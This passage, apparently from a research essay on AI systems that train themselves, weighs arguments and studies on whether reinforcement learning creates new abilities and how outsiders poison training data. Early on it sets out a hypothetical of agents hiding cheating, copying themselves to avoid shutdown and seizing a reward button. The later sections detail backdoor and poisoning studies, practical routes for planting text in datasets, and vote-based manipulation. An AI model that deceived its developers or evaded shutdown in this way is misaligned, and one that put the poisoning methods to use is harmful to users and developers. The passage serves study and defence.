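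He thinks it will break down once agents are good enough at planning to take their developers into account. An agent with a long-term goal will do worse at that goal if its developers retrain it. If it knows that they retrain any agent they catch cheating, it has a reason to hide the cheating, and perhaps to copy itself somewhere they cannot turn it off. Clumsy attempts at deception might give developers an early warning, but they would probably train those away too and believe they had solved the problem.

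The argument holds only if the agent has goals that reach beyond its current task, can predict how its developers will respond, and can deceive or escape them before they notice. Byrnes gives reasons to expect all of this from highly capable agents trained by reward, but no experiment that shows it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained was not planning against anyone, and the researchers could inspect everything it did. Their filtering still sometimes replaced obvious manipulation with a subtler kind, so trying to fix a failure can hide it even when the agent is not scheming.

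Developers could reward agents only for what they achieve in a short period, such as the next hour. This would remove much of their reason to seek power or resist correction. Byrnes accepts that it might help, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want, such as giving health advice whose benefits appear a year later.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested, more hopefully, that specification gaming also limits an agent's abilities. If developers reward an agent for scientific papers that look good, they may get convincing papers with false results, so they would have to solve much of the problem before they could build a very capable agent. Byrnes answered that people can wait to give a reward until they are sure of the result. They could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, then press a reward button only once the money is in the bank and they have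 checked where it came from. The agent would learn to make money honestly, at least until it became able to seize the button.

The commenter replied that relying on people to judge the results would be slow and expensive, and would lose most of the benefit of automation. Byrnes's answer is convincing for a goal like profit, which an owner can judge without understanding how the agent achieved it. But it is weaker for work whose mistakes take years to appear. Byrnes himself says the reward button would not produce good safety research, because experts still disagree about which safety arguments are correct.

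### Whether data is still the greater risk

Pope and colleagues tentatively ranked data above algorithms, and part of their case has since weakened. AI systems now play a larger part in research on training algorithms than they did in 2023, so it matters less that they were once closer to automating the data work. The agenda notes that even then, GPT-4 had achieved the best results on a standard test of searching for good network designs.

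The claim that algorithms are mostly value neutral also looks too broad. It is plausible for a change such as replacing attention with Hyena, but population-based training is also a change of algorithm, and in Krueger and colleagues' experiments it led agents to sacrifice present reward for future reward, which the agents' designers had tried to prevent. On Byrnes's account, a shift from imitating people to learning from rewards would matter far more, because it would remove the main reason language models behave well. Pope and colleagues count the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, as part of the algorithm, so their ranking seems to cover such changes too.

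An AI system that does algorithm research may also act as a second layer of selection. If it tries thousands of training methods and keeps those with the highest scores, it will keep a method that manipulates users as readily as one that predicts them better, unless the scores reflect the difference.

This weakens the case for supervising data first and algorithms later, though it doesn't make it safer for a system to choose its own data. Data and algorithms are hard to separate anyway for an agent that learns by acting, because changing its reward or how it explores changes its actions, which become its training data.

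## Does trial-and-error training create new abilities?

How dangerous a self-training system could be depends partly on how capable it can become. Developers already train leading language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as those in mathematics and programming, and the models score much higher afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities. It may only make a base model's rare correct answers more common, in which case pretraining limits how skilled the model can become through trial and error. Or it may produce answers the base model could not have reached.

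### Many attempts at one problem

To find out, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times, before and after training. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 is the ordinary score. With a large k, pass@k shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. If training raises a model's chance of solving problem A from 30% to 90% but lowers its chance of solving problem B from 1% to zero, its average pass@1 rises while its pass@k at large k falls.

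| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | about 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | about 96% | 50% |

The base model solves problem B in only 1% of attempts, but in 256 attempts it has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92% chance of solving it at least once. The trained model is much better for someone who asks each question once, while the base model is better for someone who can check 256 answers.

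### Evidence that the base model sets the limit

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

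In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, practice problems | Pass@256, practice problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
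| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By step 150, the model's first-attempt score on new problems had more than doubled, while its pass@256 had fallen by less than a point, or about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, it got much better at the problems it was practising but only a little better at new ones, and its pass@256 on new problems dropped by another 4.4 points. Some of the loss probably comes from training too long on the same 2,000 problems. Yue and colleagues also tried six training algorithms. Three ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and three slightly below. These results are good evidence that the training did not expand the range of problems the model could solve, but weaker evidence that such training has to shrink it.

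The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved. A model can become more skilled just by choosing better among things it could already do, as with low temperatures in the chess experiment.

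*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got them all wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. After training, it got them all right. But when its tokens were sampled randomly, the base model solved each problem within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% on a single attempt. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers correctly. In a longer run, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

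Yue and colleagues found that a model could get past the limit through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation gives the model new data from the stronger model, whereas in reinforcement learning it has only its own attempts and the verifier's scores.

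AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player by learning from its own attempts, but Yue and colleagues think language models differ because they have many more options. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. Pretraining makes the search manageable by steering the model towards sensible text, but may also steer it away from unusual solutions.

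### Problems the model never solves

A model learns nothing from the reward on a problem if all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show why for a widely used training method. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt gets the weight

(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards.

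Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one attempt in eight is correct, that attempt gets a weight of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. (Absolute Zero's rule of rewarding only tasks that the model sometimes solves steers its practice away from both cases.)

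If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that this is how training makes a model lose the ability to solve some problems. All problems share the same parameters, so until the model first solves the hard problem, training on easier ones keeps changing those parameters and making its output less varied. The rare correct approach can disappear before the model ever produces it in training.

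In Zhou's remedy, the base model first attempts each problem eight times. If at least one attempt is correct, training on that problem goes ahead as usual. If none is, the method drops the reward for that problem and penalises the model for moving away from the base model's behaviour on it. In three runs, average pass@256 on new problems was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary training and 69.1% for the base model. Average pass@1 was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary training.

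These experiments need repeating because they come from one researcher and one family of models, and some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. In one table, ordinary training loses an average of 654 problems that the base model rarely solved, but in another, the average for lost problems of all kinds is only 201. The averages for ordinary training on new problems, over three runs, also match to the decimal those Yue and colleagues had published for one run. The mechanism is still plausible, because the chance of missing a rare answer in a small group of attempts follows from simple arithmetic.

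### Training that reaches further

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting point. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can do this. *h1* (2025) describes changing the problems instead. The researchers combined simple school problems into longer ones, trained a model on them in stages, and tested it on problems of six, seven and eight steps, longer than any it had practised. Training on the ordinary school problems left the model within its original limits, but training on the combined problems made it significantly better, even when both versions had 128 attempts.

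Training could create new abilities by making a model's rare correct answers more common. If a model gets each step right half the time, it will complete eight steps in a row about once in 256 attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) is about 39%. If practice raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the whole chain 43% of the time, and its pass@128 will be almost 100%. On a chain of twenty steps, the same practice would raise its success rate from about one in a million to 12%. The model would have learned no new kind of step, but it could solve problems that nobody could in practice have got it to solve before.

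Cai and colleagues worked on the problems that a model never solves. They gave five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts a model needed. For each model, they then picked 20 to 43 problems near the limit of its ability, including some it had never solved, and trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions. Finally, they used ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems, chosen so that the model would sometimes succeed. They repeated the whole process three times for each model.

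Pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points on three mathematics tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. After training, the models could solve 226 of the 538 test problems they had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but they could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before.

The worked solutions are new data from outside, so this experiment is partly distillation. Cai and colleagues report no results for the method without the teacher, so it is hard to know how much reinforcement learning contributed. Their starting scores were also low. In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved 17.7% of MATH500, a standard test, on the first attempt. Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the same model. The test settings probably lowered the first score, and some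 of the model's improvement may come from learning to finish an answer and present it in the expected form.

### What repeated attempts can miss

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked answers at random would have about a 23% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On a school-level test, the base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, it did so for five of the six they could judge. In programming, a lucky guess is almost impossible because the code has to pass every test. Guessing probably doesn't explain their main result, though six AIME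 problems is a small sample.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers can sample a model only a limited number of times. Cai and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Training that raised the rate from 0.1% to 5% would usually look like a new ability, although the base model would have solved the problem in about a thousand attempts.

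Random typing would eventually produce any proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Saying that a base model already contains a solution therefore means little unless someone could find it in a feasible number of attempts. If the model would produce the solution once in a trillion attempts, training that makes it common has created a new ability for every practical purpose.

The experiments also used small models and fairly short training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The models answered each problem in one go, and Yue and colleagues suggest that systems that act, get feedback and try again might do better, as Silver and Sutton propose.

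### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems offer a different test, because a model cannot have copied the solution from its training data. But it is easy to mistake a solved problem for an unsolved one. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, did not know about.

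Bloom later chose the problems for a stricter test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that he considered important and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. A system gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Writing in Lean adds to the difficulty of the mathematics. OpenAI had earlier published an 18-page AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem, and its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

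A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. It solved two of these on every attempt (six attempts at one and four at the other) and the other three only some of the time. Another 172 attempts at most of the remaining problems all failed. Astra had only two to five attempts at each of those problems, so Epoch AI could easily have missed one that it would solve one time in ten. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

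These proofs show that an AI system can go beyond what people have written down. They don't show what reinforcement learning contributes, because Epoch AI tested finished systems that had access to software tools and a library of 476,000 papers, and did not test their base models.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in computer science. OpenAI warned that proofs without a formal check might contain errors, and the independent mathematicians it consulted did not endorse the results.

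OpenAI has since withdrawn or corrected some of the papers because of errors that affected their results, according to a Russian-language report, 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Some of the other proofs have Lean versions, but even these can leave doubts. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. On 26 October, the company claimed to have solved part of another prize problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but kept the 1,147-page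 proof private while a committee of physicists examined it.

A correct proof can also rely on earlier work more than it seems to. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August, used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Mathematicians build on each other's ideas too, so the results may still be valuable, but the model contributed less than it first appeared. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic has suggested the Navier–Stokes solution may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

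The same doubt applies to a claim in biology. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people may have supplied the crucial information, and the case is much weaker evidence of discovery than the Erdős proofs, which nobody had found before.

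### Beyond mathematics

The results in mathematics are evidence that training data does not cap a system's skill or the discoveries it can make by reasoning. They have no bearing on the limit on facts, because a proof needs no new facts, but finding out what an unfamiliar enzyme does usually requires measurements.

Mathematics also suits trial and error because answers are easy to check. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 256 attempts will probably include a correct answer, but someone who cannot check them and picks one at random will be right only 1% of the time. In medicine, checking a single answer can require a clinical trial.

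Even in mathematics, people want clear explanations as well as correct proofs, and a proof checker tests only for correctness. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it.

Some skills learned on problems with checkable answers may carry over to other work. Absolute Zero, for example, got better at mathematics by practicing on programs. But mathematics has checkable answers too, so that result is weak evidence that skills would carry over to subjects such as history or public policy. A model trained to give policy advice would probably be rewarded based on people's opinions of its advice, so it could increase its reward by becoming more persuasive without being right more often.

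## How easily can outsiders corrupt training data?

A system that learns from web pages or users' opinions relies on strangers for honest data, and some of them may deliberately supply dishonest data. These attempts differ in how much planted text they need and how long the harm lasts, though news reports tend to call them all "poisoning".

### Planted data and misleading pages

If strangers flood the chess model's online server with random moves, the model will play worse in general. If players lose on purpose to a bad opening, the model may overrate that opening while the rest of its play stays the same. A backdoor is harder to notice. A group could plant one by playing games in which one side makes an odd sequence of early moves, called the trigger, and the other side then gives away its queen. The model would play normally unless its opponent made those moves.

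In all these cases, the planted games change the model's parameters. An opponent could instead give the model a false guide to openings during a game. The model might lose that game, but without the guide it would play the next one as well as before. Chatbots run this risk whenever they search the web before answering. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a page ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They almost certainly found the page by searching, despite the paper's title, because a day is too short for it to have entered their training data. Blocking the page would fix the problem, whereas a falsehood learned in training stays in the parameters until more training changes it.

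### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoned text mainly as a share of the training data. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues showed that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor during pretraining. For a large model, 0.1% is a huge amount of text, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data. At every size, some models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones had far more clean text. The researchers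 also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was then noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, while the models wrote normally without it. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

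The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. The table compares 250 of them with the number that would make up 0.1% of the training data for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
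| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If attackers had to supply a fixed share of the training data, they would need to plant more documents as datasets grew, about 3.5 million for a dataset the size of Olmo 3's. If they need only a fixed number of documents, a bigger dataset doesn't add to their work, but it gives them more places to put the documents and gives developers more to search. Filtering also helps less than it seems to, because an attacker who needs 250 documents to get past a filter that catches 90% of them only has to write 2,500.

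Extra clean text may do so little because the trigger never appears in it, so the model sees no examples of what should normally follow the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for the smaller share of poisoned text.

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, making it switch from English to German. Success again depended mostly on the number of planted examples, even as their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to work more than 80% of the time, across the same range of dataset sizes.

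These behaviours are all easy to teach. Anthropic describes the ones planted in the pretraining study as simple and low-stakes, and a model that produces gibberish after a secret phrase is of little use to most attackers. Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about stealing data, a more complicated behaviour to teach: the pretraining study makes such attacks more plausible, but it does not show that 250 documents would be enough for one.

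### How long a backdoor lasts

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, cites the study as evidence that 250 documents can compromise "even very large" models. It adds that once harmful content is in a model's parameters, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain", and that successful propagandists can achieve "the permanent compromise of an AI tool".

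Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. This almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

This test was easier than a developer's real task, because the new examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. Safety training does something similar for harmful requests, which developers know the model should refuse, but they cannot write examples that target a behaviour they have not thought of.

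A harder backdoor, which makes an agent download and run a program the attacker controls, can survive ordinary training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from planted documents. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

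The researchers measured pass@32, here the share of test requests on which the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was ordinary text that could easily appear in a user's own request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to get into the agent's input, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of requests even for the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability.

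The chance of harm in a single attempt could be much lower. An agent that issued the command in 8% of its attempts at each request would score about 93%. An 8% rate is still alarming for an agent with thousands of users.

Hu and colleagues also cut the number of planted documents to 2,500 for the rare trigger and the largest model. These short documents totalled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish study. In a single training run, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of requests. Roughly the amount of planted text that reliably produced gibberish therefore had only a faint effect on a behaviour that is harder to instil, though later training did not completely remove that effect.

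### False beliefs and general damage

A false belief needs no trigger. The training data usually also contains accurate text on the same subject, but a small amount of false text can still affect a model. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in the Pile, the open dataset mentioned earlier, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to give harmful medical answers but did as well as clean models on the usual medical tests. Checking the models' answers against a database of established medical knowledge caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

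Planted text can dominate what a dataset contains about one subject even if it is a tiny share of the total. If one token in 100,000 is about a rare disease, planted text equal to 0.001% of the dataset would double the amount of text about that disease.

The effect of planted text may fade when its subject is one that people write about often. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one well-known company over a competitor. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and in the strongest version planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens. After pretraining, the smallest and largest models both favoured the promoted company about 19 percentage points more often than clean models did. After clean fine-tuning, the difference was 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest.

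Size had the opposite effect in the agent experiment, where larger models retained the backdoor better. Fine-tuning on clean examples may weaken a general preference because it changes how the model answers many ordinary questions, but those examples never include the situation that triggers a backdoor. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways, and all the models were small.

General damage follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted data with matching models trained on clean data. If ε is the corrupted share, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly

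Δ ≈ C ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A simple theory predicts that a = 2. A well-trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, where a small push hardly changes its height. The corrupted data push the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, so the error rises in proportion to ε². One-tenth of the poison would do one-hundredth of the damage.

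The measured exponent was not a whole number, so the simple theory leaves something out. Halder and colleagues think it leaves out how much models learn from rare, extreme examples, and that training that is sensitive to these examples also gives poison more influence. In the simplified model they solved, the exponent can be as low as 0.6 for one plausible choice of how common extreme examples are. One-tenth of the poison would then do about a quarter of the damage. But the damage still shrinks as poison's share of the training data does, so anyone who wants to make a model worse at everything has to add more poison as the clean data grows, while someone planting a backdoor may not need to.

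### Getting text into a dataset

An attacker also has to get the planted text into the data. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this was practical for real datasets. Some large image collections were only lists of web addresses, and a few of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and change the pictures. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections.

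Wikipedia's editors usually remove false edits, but not always before someone copies the site for a dataset. Souly and colleagues report that Carlini's team estimated an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way. Wikipedia and its sister project supply only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, so the altered text would be about 0.0026% of the total. That is still about 150 million tokens, over 300 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

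Graf and colleagues looked at the comment sections of ordinary websites. They did not post anything on real sites. Instead, they swapped planted comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the software that prepared Olmo 3's data. Among 181,857 pages from the public archive Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of those pages. The chance that a planted comment on a random page would reach the dataset was therefore about

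0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At this rate, someone would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their estimate does not account for spam protection that was not visible in the saved pages, and other developers may filter more strictly. They also tried advertisements, which did not work because the extraction software does not save the advertisers' text.

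Developers often have a model rewrite web pages before training, as the Olmo team did. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, probably because it is meant to preserve what a page says.

### Looking for poison in a finished model

If planted text gets past the filters, a developer can still examine the finished model. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 models with backdoors, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters each, so that researchers can test methods of recovering the triggers. Some of these models also show side effects that might reveal the backdoor, such as large changes in their scores on truthfulness tests.

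A scanner that looks for poisoned models by reconstructing their triggers can miss a planted bias, which has no trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of one such scanner. In a publicly available backdoored model, the scanner ranked the true trigger first and gave the model a detection score of 0.86. It flagged none of 18 models that had been poisoned without a trigger. The highest score among them was 0.24, below the 0.38 it gave one clean model. The scanner extracted fragments of the biased text from all 18 but could not recognise them as a problem. To find the bias, people would have to know which subjects to ask the models about.

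### Tay and the Pravda network

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversation, on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon had it posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack. Some of Tay's worst messages required no learning, because users had told it to repeat their words. This makes Tay an imperfect example of people corrupting a system that learns in public, though it is the usual one.

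The evidence about the Pravda network is also mixed. The network consists of about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites attract few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, argues that they may exist to influence language models, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming" in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

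In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, as The Decoder reported. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower rate. From Manchester and Bern, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked stories. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites.

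Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. If only propagandists have written about a supposed incident, a search for it will find only propaganda. This explanation is convincing for obscure stories, but it does not rule out grooming, because someone can fill a void on purpose. Lawfare treats some cases as accidents of this kind and others as deliberate. The two sets of figures are also hard to compare, because NewsGuard chose stories that the network was already pushing and the later study was small.

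Neither result is good evidence that anyone has corrupted training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a Pravda article that wasn't in its training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its title, but it quotes NewsGuard as writing that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data".

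DFRLab found that Common Crawl, a web archive used to train AI models, contained about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The archive adds around 2 billion pages a month, so the Pravda pages are a tiny share of it. DFRLab expects them to skew future models but could not test this, because it used Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with public parameters whose training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

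Its tests with older material had mixed results. Given the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A Chinese network failed because most of its pages loaded their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the pages were saved empty.

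A model's ability to recite an article also doesn't show that it believes the article. It may be able to complete a famous hoax word for word and still call it a hoax when asked. To find out whether propaganda has changed a model's beliefs, researchers would have to compare that model with a similar one trained without the propaganda, as Graf and colleagues did with their small models.

### Poison Fountain

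In January 2026, a group of people in the technology industry launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to add links leading AI crawlers to corrupted data. The 250-document study inspired the campaign, according to *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a Register article reposted by Briefly. The Register's source, who asked to remain anonymous, works for a large US technology company.

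The organisers consider AI a threat, and they open their statement of purpose by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned about AI's dangers. They do not expect regulation to help, because they think the technology has already spread too far. Red Hot Cyber links their distrust to the money that large AI companies spend on lobbying.

People disagreed about the plan in the forum thread *Poison Fountain*. One objected that bad data would never make the leading companies give up. A supporter answered that making AI worse for a while would allow time for more serious action. Another supporter thought poisoning could work like copy protection, with clean data going to companies that paid for it, but a critic pointed out that there is nothing like this on the campaign's website. Elsewhere, people doubted that material so easy to identify would get through developers'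 filters.

The campaign also seems to misread the study. The 250 documents planted one behaviour that appeared only after a trigger and left the models otherwise normal, which is not what someone trying to hold back AI would want. If Halder and colleagues are right, lowering a model's overall quality requires corrupting a substantial share of its data. DFRLab thinks smaller developers are more likely to rely on public archives and less likely to filter them carefully, so the campaign could hurt them more than the large companies it opposes.

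AI crawlers can put a heavy load on websites, so some owners want to make scraping unprofitable. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a program that tries to do this by feeding the crawlers nonsense. This could work even if no model is trained on the nonsense, because collecting it and filtering it out both cost money.

### When the system chooses what to learn from

Outsiders can probably corrupt training data more easily when a system gathers its own. The Olmo team could examine its dataset before training and try different filters, but a system that reads and trains overnight might learn from a planted page before anyone has seen it.

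The choices of a system that gathers its own data may also be easy to predict. A system that tried to fill the gaps in its own knowledge, as Pope and colleagues imagine, would seek out data voids, where a propagandist has the least competition. A system that looked for novelty would be no safer, since anyone can invent something new. People can already study the filters of open projects such as Olmo, and Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use this knowledge to get past them. If a system kept its rules secret, a patient attacker could still learn about them by watching what it collected.

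There would also be much less difference between a misleading page and poisoned data for a system that gathers its own training data. The chatbots that praised the hot-dog journalist probably kept nothing from his page after they answered. A system that trained on its search results could store the ranking in its parameters and use it later without searching. An agent that acts in the world could pick up harmful tools as well as false facts.

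Learning from experience offers some protection against planted beliefs. It can correct those that an experiment can test, but not those about politics or history. It helps much less against a backdoor, because the chess model would play normally until an opponent used the trigger.

Outsiders can also corrupt training data through user ratings. Many developers periodically update their models with feedback from the public, and they have assumed that one person's votes will have little effect among everyone else's. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could implant a false fact using only questions and votes, without being able to write the answers. The attack worked by getting the model to produce the false claim some of the time and voting for it when it did.

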